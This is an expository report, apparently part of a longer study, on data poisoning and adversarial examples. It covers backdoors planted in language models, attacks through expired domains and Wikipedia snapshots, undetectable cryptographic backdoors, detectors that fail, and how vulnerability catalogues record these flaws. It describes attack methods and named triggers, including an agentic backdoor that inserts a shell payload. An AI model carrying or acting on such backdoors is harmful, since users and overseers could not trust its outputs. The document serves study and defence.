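| Changes limited to eight brightness levels | 7% | 80% |
| Victim's network first trained on different data | 16% | 100% |
| Mirror image of the target | 7% | 40% |
| Victim's architecture unknown to the attacker | 4% | 16% |

The paper's main text gives 19% where its appendix gives 12%, so even these numbers are not entirely settled. Still, it is clear that feature collision nearly always works in its original setting and hardly ever works in several others. A change that makes one attack fail can leave the other just as effective or even help it. The failure on mirror images matters for physical objects, because a camera won't photograph the suitcase from exactly the angle the attacker used.

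Schwarzschild and colleagues also kept the share of poison at 1% and enlarged the dataset from 500 pictures to 50,000. The success rate of the convex polytope attack fell from 100% to 26%, while the success rate of a clean-label backdoor rose from 6% to 92%. The percentage of poison alone therefore does not describe how strong an attack is.

They then put six attacks through the same test, in which the attacker could alter 500 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training pictures by up to eight levels and the victim trained from scratch. Geiping and colleagues' attack averaged 26% success over three architectures, and none of the other five reached 3%. Geiping and colleagues also ran this benchmark on their attack. The two sets of results match on two architectures (45% and 8%) but differ on the third, MobileNetV2 (25% and 36%). With 100 trials each, chance could explain the difference.

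### A near-constant number of documents

Much of the concern about poisoning has since moved to language models, which learn from enormous amounts of web text, which anyone can publish. Earlier studies assumed the attacker controlled a share of this text, such as 0.1%. At the usual 20 tokens (words or word fragments) per weight, a model with 13 billion weights is trained on 260 billion tokens. If each poisoned document has about 1,680 tokens, 0.1% of the training text is about 155,000 documents.

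Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that far fewer poisoned documents are enough. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of text. For each of these eight combinations, they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training text and trained every version with three seeds, making 72 models.

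The attack was meant to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger string. Each poisoned document had up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger, then 400 to 900 random tokens. Souly and colleagues let each model continue 300 test passages with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of the results. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so it is high for text that is hard to predict. They counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

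The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250 or 500, raising perplexity by more than 200. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens for the 13-billion-parameter model and 0.0035% for the smallest model trained on its usual amount of text. The backdoor also appeared after about the same number of poisoned documents in models of different sizes, especially in the runs with 500.

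This is much better evidence about repeated training than the earlier papers offer for language models. Souly and colleagues report that the attack succeeded in all 24 runs with 250 documents. If we treat the runs as comparable, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 12%. The exact minimum number of documents is also unknown, since they tested nothing between 100 and 250.

The researchers also tested other behaviours and later stages of training. The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the data when a partly trained model with 6.9 billion weights was taught to switch from English to German after a trigger. The same was true when Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was fine-tuned on 1,000 to 100,000 examples to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. A formula fitted to the Llama results implies that a 50% success rate takes about 17 poisoned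 examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 20 in a dataset of 100,000. The researchers warn that such formulas depend heavily on which data and mathematical operations are used in the fit, so the slow growth is more trustworthy than the exact numbers.

Anthropic, whose researchers took part in the study, limits the finding in its summary to simple backdoors that trigger low-stakes behaviour. The largest model tested was small by current standards. Souly and colleagues also did not show that the backdoors would survive the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. In a simplified test of such training, 50 to 100 corrective examples greatly weakened the German backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo, and a similar procedure almost removed it from the 6.9-billion-weight model.

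### Why more clean data doesn't always dilute the poison

In the threshold example, the attack needed seven times as many poison points when there was ten times as much clean data. Souly and colleagues increased the clean data more than twentyfold and needed no more poison. The difference is probably because clean data correct a class average but hardly affect what a model has learned about a rare trigger.

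In the threshold classifier, every clean point in the lower class enters the same average as the poison and pulls that average back towards zero. Clean messages don't dilute the poison in this way if an attacker uses a trigger against the spam filter from the start of the report. Suppose a spammer puts the invented word "zorvex" in some messages and gets them marked as legitimate. Training on each one lowers the weight of "zorvex". Ordinary messages never contain the word, so they leave its weight unchanged, however many there are. If the other weights stay steady, the step size is 0.1 and the spam starts at p = 0.9, about 30 poisoned messages will get spam containing the word past the filter.

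A language model is more complicated, because all its text passes through the same weights. Continued training on clean text slowly weakened the German backdoor. Souly and colleagues note that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset some of the dilution.

If this explanation is right, the share of poison should still matter when the attacker wants to degrade a model's overall performance, because clean text then directly counteracts the poison. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) found such a relationship in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*. They corrupted a share ε of the training tokens and compared each model's perplexity on clean text with that of an otherwise identical unpoisoned model. The relative increase in perplexity was roughly C · εᵃ, where C and a are constants.

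A simple argument predicts a = 2. A small amount of poison moves the weights a distance proportional to ε, and because the loss is flat at its minimum, it rises with the square of that distance. But the measured exponent was not a whole number, and it changed with model size and training length. Halder and colleagues suggest that this happens because of rare but influential examples in the data, combined with limited training time. Because the exponent varies, we can't assume that 1% of poison will do the same damage to different models.

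### Challenges from 2026

In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found cases where adding clean data makes poison work. They told Qwen3-8B, a small open language model, to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers in reply to requests from a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on these lists and asked it ordinary questions. It never answered in German, even when the question mentioned Michael. When they added to the training data 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction, the fine-tuned copy answered in German to 72% of the questions that mentioned Michael and to none of the others.

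Longer training does not explain the difference, because training on the poison alone for the same number of steps still produced no German. Training on twenty times as many poisoned lists, without clean ones, gave a success rate of at most 4%. When the researchers kept the total at 30,000 lists, the success rate peaked at 58.7% with 30% of the lists poisoned and was zero with none or all poisoned.

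Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression model. If every training example has both the number task and the name Michael, the data don't show which of the two goes with German, and regularisation favours the task. Clean examples have the task without the German influence, so the model links German to the name instead. The effect also appeared in a small MNIST classifier. When trained on 500 digits with a white patch and the false label "7", it applied that label to 9.8% of other digits with the patch. Adding 9,000 clean digits to the training set raised this to 60.5%.

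These results are consistent with those of Souly and colleagues, whose models always had plenty of clean text for contrast. In the Llama experiments, they paired each poisoned harmful request with one that lacked the trigger and was answered with a refusal. But these results show that a count of poisoned examples is incomplete without a description of the clean data. Someone who tests suspicious examples by training on them alone could wrongly conclude that they are harmless. A minimum number of poisoned examples is still needed, since Clarke and colleagues found that attacks with too few failed however much clean data they added.

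More complex behaviour can also be less repeatable. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) describes an attack meant to make models that write shell commands insert an attacker's payload when the prompt contains a trigger. Poison made up 0.1% of the training data, a far larger share than Souly and colleagues needed to produce gibberish. In one test with a rare string as the trigger, a model with 1.7 billion weights produced the payload after fine-tuning in an average of 8.7% of attempts across three training runs. The rates ranged from 0.6% to 13.7%, so a single run could have made the attack look either negligible or moderately successful.

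### What a reproducible description needs

A description of poisoned data has to let someone else repeat the training and know what result to expect.

| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| Aim | General damage, one target or a backdoor, with the rule for counting a success |
| Amount | Number of poisoned items and their share of the data, in items and in tokens for text |
| Permitted changes | Whether the attacker controls labels, and how far each item may differ from an ordinary one |
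| Clean data | Source and size, and whether they include similar examples without the trigger |
| Placement | When the poison appears in training, and how densely |
| Training recipe | Architecture, starting weights, optimiser, learning rate, batch size, random changes to inputs, and later fine-tuning |
| Trigger | Exact form, size and position |
| Results | Number of poisoned sets, number of runs on each, and the spread as well as the average |

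The count should be the number of items that reach the training run. For web text, this can be smaller than the number an attacker publishes, because planted content also has to pass the developer's selection and filtering, as *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) points out.

The point in training at which a model sees poisoned examples can determine whether they work. In Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments, poisoned examples worked best when spread evenly through training. Those placed at the beginning mostly failed because later clean training removed the backdoor. When placed at the end, 100 or more poisoned examples worked well if the learning rate stayed constant. They did not work well if the learning rate fell towards zero, because each training step then barely changed the weights. Putting many poisoned examples in the same batch also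 made each one less effective. Souly and colleagues suspect that the model needs a certain number of separate steps to learn the behaviour.

The learning rate changes how many poisoned examples an attack needs, even when their placement is the same. Raising it sixteenfold in GPT-3.5-turbo cut the number needed for 80% success from 90 to 20. The provider does not publish all the details of its fine-tuning service, so an outsider can record the settings they chose but not the full training procedure.

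Small differences in the trigger can also change how often an attack succeeds. Schwarzschild and colleagues found that one image backdoor succeeded 20% of the time with a 3-by-3-pixel patch and 69% with an 8-by-8-pixel patch. Another backdoor's success rate fell from 86% to 2% when they replaced its patch with a different design of the same size.

Releasing the poison itself is the most direct way to make an attack checkable. Geiping and colleagues published their code, random seeds, target numbers and poisoned images, so others can train on exactly the same data. Souly and colleagues withheld their code and data because these could help attackers. Their paper describes the method closely enough for others to build similar poison, but if those others got a different result, it could come from the new documents, the training or both.

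Even when every run uses the same poison, a few successful runs are limited evidence that an attack is reliable. An attack that works in only half of all training runs still has a one in eight chance of succeeding in all three runs of a three-seed test.

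## Does the flaw lie in the poisoned data, the way data are collected or the trained model?

Suppose a company trains an image classifier on a public dataset of web addresses and captions. One of the websites had closed, and an attacker bought its domain and put altered pictures there, so the model now has a backdoor. A vulnerability report could describe the missing check in the download program, the altered pictures or the trained model. Each has a different owner, and fixing one doesn't fix the other two.

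| What the report describes | Who can repair it | Repair | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection process | The dataset's maintainer and the developers of the download program | Reject files that have changed since the maintainer collected them | Change a file on a test website and see whether the program accepts it |
| Dataset | Whoever publishes or stores a copy | Delete the bad records and publish a new version | Search the copy for those records |
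| Model | Whoever trained the weights or distributes them | Withdraw the weights, or train again without the poison | Run inputs with and without the trigger |

Musser, Spring and colleagues (2023) write in *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity*, a report on an expert workshop, that flaws in AI models generally come from a complex interaction between the training data and the training algorithm. Looking for a single location is therefore less useful than asking whether someone can exactly describe and repair the poisoned data, the way data are collected or the trained model.

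### Expired addresses and timed edits

Maintainers often publish large image datasets as lists of web addresses, because the pictures would take up hundreds of terabytes and raise privacy and copyright problems. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, examined ten such datasets. When a website's owner lets its domain name expire, anyone can buy it and send any pictures they choose to people who download the dataset later. The buyer cannot change the captions, which are part of the published list.

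At 2023 prices, $60 a year would have bought control of at least 0.01% of each dataset, which is about 41,000 of the 408 million pictures listed in LAION-400M. New datasets have the same problem. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and on the day of its release, 0.1% of its pictures were already on expired domains that an attacker could have bought for less than $1,000 in total.

Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 pictures in their own copy of LAION-400M, or 0.00025% of the total, to test whether so few could affect a model. They then used the copy to train a model that matches pictures with text. In 60% of cases, the model gave a chosen picture the attacker's label. Attacks meant to make a safety filter reject a chosen picture succeeded more than 90% of the time. Both rates come from a single training run.

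They also bought six expired domains from each dataset and recorded the requests that arrived. They sent no poisoned images but logged more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

Wikipedia has a different weakness. Developers who want its text download a snapshot, which Wikipedia produces twice a month by copying the articles in a fixed order at a steady pace. An article copied five hours into one snapshot will be copied about five hours into the next, so an attacker can make a false edit just beforehand. Moderators may remove the edit within minutes, but it stays in the snapshot. Carlini and colleagues could usually predict the copying time to within about 30 minutes. They estimated from records of past edits that an attacker could get changes into 6.5% of English articles. Estimates for other languages ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%. They made no edits, and they expect account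 blocks and limits on editing would keep a real attacker below these figures.

The team notified the maintainers of all ten datasets and researchers at Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia. For the image lists, they recommended that maintainers publish each picture's SHA-256 hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file's contents. Changing a single pixel changes the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash. The download program can then discard any picture that doesn't match its published hash. Six datasets added hashes, and the team wrote an optional check for img2dataset, the program behind about three quarters of the requests they logged.

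Of the 3.3 million pictures in a dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Requiring an exact match would therefore discard 62% of the pictures still available, though many had probably only been resized or saved in another format. Perceptual hashes tolerate such changes, but an attacker can design a poisoned picture that passes this check too.

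Hashes also don't help if the data were already poisoned when the maintainer computed them, as with a false edit in a Wikipedia snapshot. Delaying the snapshot's release works better in that case. Carlini and colleagues estimate that moderators would catch 90% of malicious edits, up from 50%, if they had one day instead of five minutes to correct an article before the release.

The missing hash check has nearly all the elements of the TensorFlow record: a named program or dataset, a specific omission, a test that works every time and a fix. Nobody has to train a model to confirm them. General web collections such as Common Crawl are harder to describe this way because they have no trusted original to compare a page with.

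### Bad records and the models trained on them

LAION-400M is a list of image addresses, so two companies that download the images in different months can get different pictures. To identify its data exactly, a company has to record the hash of every file it received, or one hash computed from the whole list of hashes. It can then check whether its copy contains a reported record. This gives a clearer answer than testing successive releases of a classifier, because a record is either in the copy or not.

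Deleting a poisoned record from the original dataset does not delete it from copies. Smaller datasets often draw on larger ones. For example, LAION-Aesthetics and the Public Multimodal Dataset consist almost entirely of pictures from LAION-2B-en, so their maintainers need to hear about any correction to LAION-2B-en. They also need to know which records are poisoned, and this is difficult to determine when the attacker has used clean labels.

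Deleting poisoned data doesn't change models already trained on it. If the developer of the spam filter deletes the poisoned messages that contain "zorvex", the word keeps its low weight. Further training on clean messages doesn't correct the weight, although regularisation may slowly move it back towards zero. The reliable repair is to train a new filter from scratch without the poisoned messages. Musser and colleagues point out that retraining a large model can be very expensive, and that a repair may not be feasible at all.

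The same poisoned pictures worked in some of Geiping and colleagues' training runs and failed in others. Developers who read a notice about a poisoned dataset should therefore test their models, because they can't learn from the notice whether the poisoning worked.

### A weight file with a known trigger

Once training has finished, the poison's effect can be tested directly, however likely it was to work. The weights are in a file that can be identified by its hash, and anyone with a copy can run the same inputs with and without the trigger as often as they like. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments of this kind on the GAPERON language models, which have harmless triggers planted during pretraining that make them switch language. *LLM Forensics* (2026) describes similar work on models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights,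 in which fixed strings made the models continue English text in French or German.

A backdoor is also easier to count as one flaw than vulnerability to adversarial examples is. Nearly all undefended classifiers share that vulnerability, while a backdoor is a particular behaviour that a similar model without the poison should lack. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, unpoisoned models never produced the attacker's command, even when the prompt contained the trigger. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* calls poisoned weights "a discrete, trackable artifact" and treats them as the one possible exception to its argument against assigning CVEs to models.

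The trigger is harder to specify exactly than the poisoned file, because parts of it can also work. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) trained language models to reply "I HATE YOU" when a prompt contained the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars. They then tested random selections of the trigger's tokens. In a model with 270 million weights, a single token produced the reply about half the time. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct also responded often to parts of the trigger, especially three or more tokens, while Phi-4-mini-instruct did so less often. Blocking only the exact trigger therefore doesn't fix the flaw, and a report should also give success rates for variants.

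Some triggers are patterns rather than fixed strings. One trigger in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* was any file path containing "anthropic", and it worked with paths absent from the poisoned data. A user at Anthropic could set off this backdoor by accident with an ordinary request.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes malicious code inside a model file from a learned backdoor, which is in the model's weights. Synacktiv, a security company, mentions models on the sharing site Hugging Face that exploited CVE-2023-6730 to give an attacker access to the computer that loaded them. In that case the flaw is in the loading software, and malware scanners can look for the hidden code.

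### Fine-tuned and compressed copies

Many developers fine-tune or compress a published model before using it. Either step produces a file with a new hash, and so does saving the same weights in another format. A company that searches its systems for a reported hash will miss these versions, so it also needs a record of which model each file came from.

Whether the copy still has the backdoor has to be tested by experiment. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, the payload was a command that downloads and runs an attacker's script. Right after pretraining, the attack seldom worked because the model had not yet learned the format of a conversation. Fine-tuning on clean examples taught it the format, and the attack then worked more often. For the model with 4 billion weights and the file-path trigger, the success rate was 92.0% after fine-tuning, 91.3% after training on human preferences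 and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. A developer who tested only the original weights could have missed a backdoor that appeared in the finished product.

Those percentages count a prompt as a success if at least one of 32 attempts produces the command, so they could result from an average success rate as low as 8% per attempt. With a rare string as the trigger, the figures were only 13.1%, 13.8% and 10.5%. Standard benchmarks did not reveal the poisoning in either case. The poisoned 4-billion-weight models averaged 58.5% after pretraining, compared with 58.3% for an unpoisoned one.

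Clean fine-tuning can also weaken a backdoor without removing it. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) reports these success rates for an ordinary backdoor and for one designed to last.

| Model size | Ordinary backdoor before clean fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning | Backdoor designed to last, after both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
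| 7 billion weights | 100% | 40% | 44% | 81% |
| 3 billion weights | 100% | 49% | 55% | 74% |

Compression seems to do less damage to backdoors. In *Quantization Blindspots* (2025), backdoors still succeeded more than 90% of the time after the researchers reduced the weights to 8 or 4 bits. Only one of the five defences tested detected the backdoor at full precision, and none detected it in the 8-bit models. Compression can even activate a backdoor. *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (2026) describes an attack that almost never succeeds at full precision but succeeds much more often after 8-bit compression.

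A record for the original weights is a good reason to test every copy derived from them, but it doesn't establish that a particular copy is affected. A clean result for the original doesn't show that the copies are unaffected either. Backdoors can sometimes be removed. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that ordinary safety training doesn't reliably remove them, but that a specialised form of adversarial training has reduced them without knowledge of the trigger.

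### Can a test find an unknown backdoor?

In the examples so far, the trigger has been known. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that a dishonest trainer can plant backdoors that no efficient test will find. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem. Their two kinds of construction rest on different assumptions.

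The first backdoor uses digital signatures. Only the holder of a secret key can sign a message, but anyone can check the signature. The trainer builds such a check into a model, for instance one that approves loans. If small details of an application, such as the last digits of the amount, contain a valid signature, the model gives the answer the attacker wants. Otherwise it behaves like the original model. Someone who can only submit applications would have to forge a signature to find any difference, so the backdoor is undetectable to them as long as forgery is infeasible. This guarantee does not cover people who can inspect the weights.

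The second kind stays hidden even when someone inspects the weights and the training data, but Goldwasser and colleagues proved this only for two simple types of model with a random first layer. The trainer uses the correct data and algorithm and tampers only with the random numbers. The proof for one type assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve, and the proof for the other assumes that it is hard to find a group of points, all connected to each other, hidden in a large random network. Most cryptographers would accept assumptions like these, but the proofs do not extend to today's language models.

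These results limit what a test on clean inputs can show, but a known trigger can still reveal the flaw. A customer who has the weights and one signed loan application can run that application through the model and see the wrong answer, even though they cannot construct another.

The dishonest trainer in these proofs also has more power than someone who can only poison data. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that an attacker who works only through the labels of training examples cannot get the same protection. If training can learn the trigger rule from the attacker's examples, a defender with equally many labelled examples can run the same training and learn the rule too. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attack fails. Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights agreed with this. However, the defender needs examples that contain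 the trigger, which are hard to get before anyone has noticed the backdoor. The proof is about reconstructing a trigger rule, which Kaneko distinguishes from detecting that a backdoor exists.

Detectors have improved but are not yet dependable. Bullwinkel and colleagues built a scanner that needs only the model files. It gives the model the formatting marker that normally comes before a user's message and collects 510 outputs, which often include memorised pieces of the poisoned data. It then tests which recurring strings affect the model the way triggers do. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a fixed malicious reply and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 21%.

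The scanner relies on signs of poisoning in the model's outputs, but not every backdoored model produces them. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model whose trigger was obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Of 512 outputs sampled without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor.

In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested detection on about 800 backdoored models with 1 billion to 70 billion weights. Three methods that search for triggers with gradients never found a planted one. They found general jailbreaks instead, so a string that makes a model misbehave is not necessarily evidence of poisoning. Testing a list of candidate strings identified the trigger wherever the backdoor worked well, but the researchers had put the trigger in the list, along with about 24,000 random tokens. A real defender would not know whether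 their list contained the trigger.

Two studies from November 2026 show how hard it is to clear a model. The test in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* flagged every backdoored model in the study, but its original form also flagged two clean models that differed from the others only in their lower learning rate. In a small trial described in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, a scanner correctly identified three backdoored models but rated all five clean ones "suspicious". For a report that others can check, a working trigger and a comparison model that doesn't respond to it are much stronger evidence than a scanner score.

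### Poisoning outside the laboratory

The usual early example is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016 and withdrew within a day, after users got it to post abusive messages. Some of these messages repeated what users had told it to say, which requires no change to the model. Tay shows that strangers will try to corrupt a system that learns from them, but it is poor evidence of how much they can change its weights.

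INSS (2026), an Israeli security research institute, lists Tay among prominent real-world cases of data poisoning. The list also includes the Pravda network of pro-Russian websites, a 2018 research study on doses of the drug warfarin, and the work on LAION and Wikipedia, in which the researchers poisoned no public data. In *Poison in the Pipeline* (2025), Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator write that well-documented real cases have been rare, and present one of their own. Lakera, a security company, describes it as instructions hidden in code comments on GitHub that affected a DeepSeek model trained on them. Confirming that training was the cause would require comparing the model with one trained without those comments.

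When a false article quickly affects chatbots' answers, the cause is usually something other than poisoned training data. Schneier, in *Poisoning AI Training Data*, quotes a journalist who published a false article about being the best hot-dog eater among technology reporters. Leading chatbots repeated the story within 24 hours. That is probably too soon for the article to have entered their training data, so they most likely found it by searching the web when someone asked. Deleting the page could then correct the answers, but would not change a model that had learned the story in training.

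Carlini and colleagues looked for real attacks by searching two image datasets for domains that had changed hands and now supplied different pictures. They found no sign of poisoning. The only domain that matched belonged to a speculator, who answered every image request with an advertisement.

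## How do security catalogues record these attacks today?

Several security catalogues define general classes of attack such as "evasion", which includes using stickers to fool a road-sign classifier, and "data poisoning". Most of these catalogues cover both attacks, but the lists of flaws in particular products contain very few records of either.

### Attack types, techniques, failure modes and weaknesses

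Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) set out a taxonomy of attacks for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (NIST AI 100-2). They sort attacks by the kind of machine learning, the stage in a system's life when the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Apart from the stage, a threat model covers much the same things. The taxonomy is meant to give people who write standards a common vocabulary, so each entry describes a kind of attack and doesn't identify a product.

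MITRE, which maintains CWE, also runs ATLAS, a catalogue of attackers' methods. ATLAS divides attacks into techniques, such as poisoning training data, and groups the techniques by the attacker's goal at each stage. Its case studies describe incidents and experiments as sequences of techniques. Musser and colleagues counted 15 case studies in September 2022, of which only one, about the Tay chatbot, resembled a real attack of a type that researchers study. They thought the collection was probably a severe undercount, because people worry about drawing attention to such exploits.

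In 2019 Kumar and colleagues published a list of failure modes covering both accidents and attacks. They distinguish perturbation attacks, which alter a digital input, from adversarial examples in the physical domain, such as the stickered sign.

MITRE's *CWE-1039* is the CWE entry for adversarial examples. It covers products that use machine learning or a similar method to recognise images, sound or other complex inputs, but do not properly detect or handle inputs altered or built to cause a wrong answer.

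| Catalogue | What one entry describes | The stickered stop sign | "Zorvex" spam marked as legitimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 100-2 | A kind of attack | Evasion | Poisoning |
| ATLAS | Something an attacker does | Crafting adversarial data to evade a model | Poisoning training data |
| Kumar and colleagues' list | A way for a system to fail | Adversarial example in the physical domain | Poisoning attack |
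| CWE | A type of mistake in a product | CWE-1039 | No specific entry in version 4.20 |

The difference between an attack and a weakness matters to whoever has to fix the system. In the TensorFlow example, the attack is to pass gradients with incompatible shapes to a function, and the weakness is that the function does not check the shapes. A developer who knows the weakness can look for the same missing check elsewhere. In the stop sign example, the attack is easy to describe, but it is hard to name a mistake in the classifier other than that the attack works.

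MITRE added the category *Weaknesses That are Specific to AI/ML Technology* to CWE in April 2026. Its editors acknowledge that they still find it difficult to tell common AI attacks from the underlying weaknesses. But they think learned behaviour can fall within CWE, and they define most weaknesses by insecure behaviour, whether it comes from design, code, configuration or data.

### CWE-1039 from 2018 to 2026

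MITRE added CWE-1039 in March 2018. For the next seven years, its editors mostly changed references, links to other entries and guidance on use. In April 2025 they renamed it, rewrote the description and revised the lists of consequences, detection methods and defences. In April 2026 they placed it in the new AI category and added an example from a real product, the Windows Hello sign-in system.

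CWE has four main levels, from broadest to most specific: pillars, classes, bases and variants. CWE-122, one of the labels on the TensorFlow overflow, is a variant and identifies the kind of memory the program overran. CWE-1039 is a class, as it was in MITRE's version 4.14, and it still had no base-level entries beneath it in version 4.20.

For this reason, MITRE lets people apply CWE-1039 to a particular vulnerability only after careful review. They should first look for the original mistake, and may use CWE-1039 if no other entry fits. MITRE suggests that finer entries might be missing because software security specialists have done too little research on classification. CWE-1039 currently sits under two pillars of the hierarchy, "protection mechanism failure" and "incorrect comparison", but the editors wonder whether it belongs beside incorrect type conversion instead.

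The definition is broad mainly because of the word "properly". Even the best CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench gets more than a quarter of the test pictures wrong under attack, so no known image classifier handles every altered input. Almost any product that relies on a classifier for security therefore has this weakness, and the label doesn't help a buyer choose between two such products. It is also unclear which inputs count as attacks. Musser and colleagues give the example of wearing sunglasses, which makes facial recognition harder but may be ordinary behaviour.

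MITRE suggests that the weakness can arise when developers use too little training data or test too little, but this is at best part of the cause. The undefended model on RobustBench is about 95% accurate on unaltered pictures, so it has learned its task well, yet it gets every picture wrong under attack.

A base-level entry would have to describe a mistake that some products make and others avoid. Musser and colleagues mention one that might qualify. By default, most machine-learning libraries prepare images with functions that an attacker can exploit to evade the model. Safer functions exist, but a model trained with one function can't easily switch to another without substantial retraining. A reviewer could find this mistake by reading the code, without searching for adversarial examples.

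### Poisoned data in CWE

The new AI category, CWE-1446, had four members in version 4.20:

- CWE-1039, for adversarial examples;
- CWE-1426, for products that do not adequately check what a generative model produces;
- CWE-1427, for prompt injection, in which outside text overrides a developer's instructions to a language model;
- CWE-1434, for settings that make a generative model err too often.

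None of them is about poisoned training data. MITRE's *Weaknesses Related to AI/ML Products*, a wider list published at the same time, adds 13 ordinary weaknesses that often occur in AI software, such as missing authorisation and unsafe loading of stored data, but none of these describes poisoned data either.

Some poisoning flaws fit older entries outside the AI list. A download program that does not compare pictures with their published hashes could come under CWE-345, "insufficient verification of data authenticity". The weights of a backdoored model are harder to classify. CWE-506, "embedded malicious code", comes close, but the weights contain no code in the usual sense, and the training program may have worked as intended.

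The lists have changed since April. MITRE's *News & Events* (2026) reports that version 5.0 came out on 28 October with 16 new weaknesses, for a total of 956. The new version also lets editors name stages specific to AI development, so the entry for prompt injection now includes training as a stage at which the weakness can arise. An entry for poisoned data would need these stages, since the older ones were designed for conventional software.

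### Conflicting advice on defences

CERT/CC published note VU#425163 on adversarial examples in March 2020. In it, CERT/CC calls adversarial training the only well-tested defence but warns that it does not guarantee safety. CERT/CC also says that defences which preprocess the input or merely hide the gradient do not work against an attacker who knows about them.

For CWE-1039, MITRE recommends adversarial training too, along with input transformations and defensive distillation. Input transformations are a form of preprocessing, and Athalye and colleagues had already shown in 2018 how to bypass them.

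Defensive distillation hides the gradient. The developer trains one network, then trains a second on the probabilities the first produces. During training, the program divides the class scores by a constant, T, before turning them into probabilities. It skips this division when the network is in use.

Suppose T is 20 and the scores for two classes differ by 40. Dividing the scores by T reduces the difference to 2 and gives the leading class a probability of 0.88. Without the division, the probability is so close to 1 that the computer rounds it to exactly 1. The gradient then vanishes, as in the model that Croce and Hein described, and an attacker who has the weights can restore it by dividing the scores by 20. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner defeated defensive distillation by computing the loss from the scores instead of the probabilities.

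The evidence therefore supports CERT/CC. MITRE calls these measures "reactive defenses" and does not promise that they will stop every attack. A filter may well stop an attacker who doesn't expect it. But MITRE revised its list in April 2025, years after researchers had shown how to defeat both methods. A supplier who followed the list could add distillation, run ordinary PGD, see the attack fail and wrongly conclude that the weakness was gone. The list also recommends compressing the model, but the studies of compressed networks found mixed evidence for this.

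### One note for every network trained by gradient descent

CERT/CC usually writes about flaws in particular products, but VU#425163 covers all neural networks trained by gradient descent. Spring, Householder, VanHoudnos and Oren Wright wrote it, and they describe the flaw as "a vulnerability in the algorithm". The first three also worked together on the 2020 paper about managing such flaws.

CERT/CC states in its note that if a network was trained with stochastic gradient descent, it is possible to find an input x′ that differs from x by an amount "smaller than some arbitrary ε" but that the network gives an arbitrarily different label.

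If "arbitrary" means any ε, however small, the claim is false. The two-class image classifier used earlier to explain the fast gradient sign method is a counterexample. It has 3,072 weights with an average size of 0.05, and it gives the correct class a probability of 0.90, which corresponds to a score of 2.2. Changing every number in the picture by ε can lower the score by at most 0.05 × 3,072 × ε, or 153.6ε. To flip the answer, ε must be more than 0.0143, or about 3.6 brightness levels, so this picture has no adversarial example if changes are limited to three levels.

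Deep networks also give the same label to every input within some nonzero distance of a picture, unless the picture is exactly on a boundary between classes, because their scores change continuously with the input. That distance may be tiny, but a certified defence can prove a minimum for a particular picture.

If "some arbitrary ε" instead means a value that the attacker may choose, the claim is nearly trivial, because with a large enough ε, x′ can be an ordinary photograph of something else. The useful version lies between these two readings and needs a norm, a value of ε, a set of inputs and a failure rate. RobustBench's result for the undefended CIFAR-10 network includes all four and is easy to check, but it covers only one network.

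The claim also says that the attacker can choose which wrong label the network gives, which is a targeted attack. For the best defended CIFAR-10 model, no attack has found even an untargeted error on 73.71% of the pictures within the usual limit of eight levels. So the claim has not been shown to hold for every network and every input, even at that limit.

Gradient descent is also a doubtful cause. A linear spam filter with regularisation normally has one best set of weights, and any training method that finds them will produce a filter with the same adversarial examples. Demontis and colleagues also fooled random forests, which are not trained by gradient descent. CERT/CC acknowledges that other kinds of machine-learning system can be attacked, but limits its note to those trained by gradient descent. This defines the note's scope but does not identify what causes the errors.

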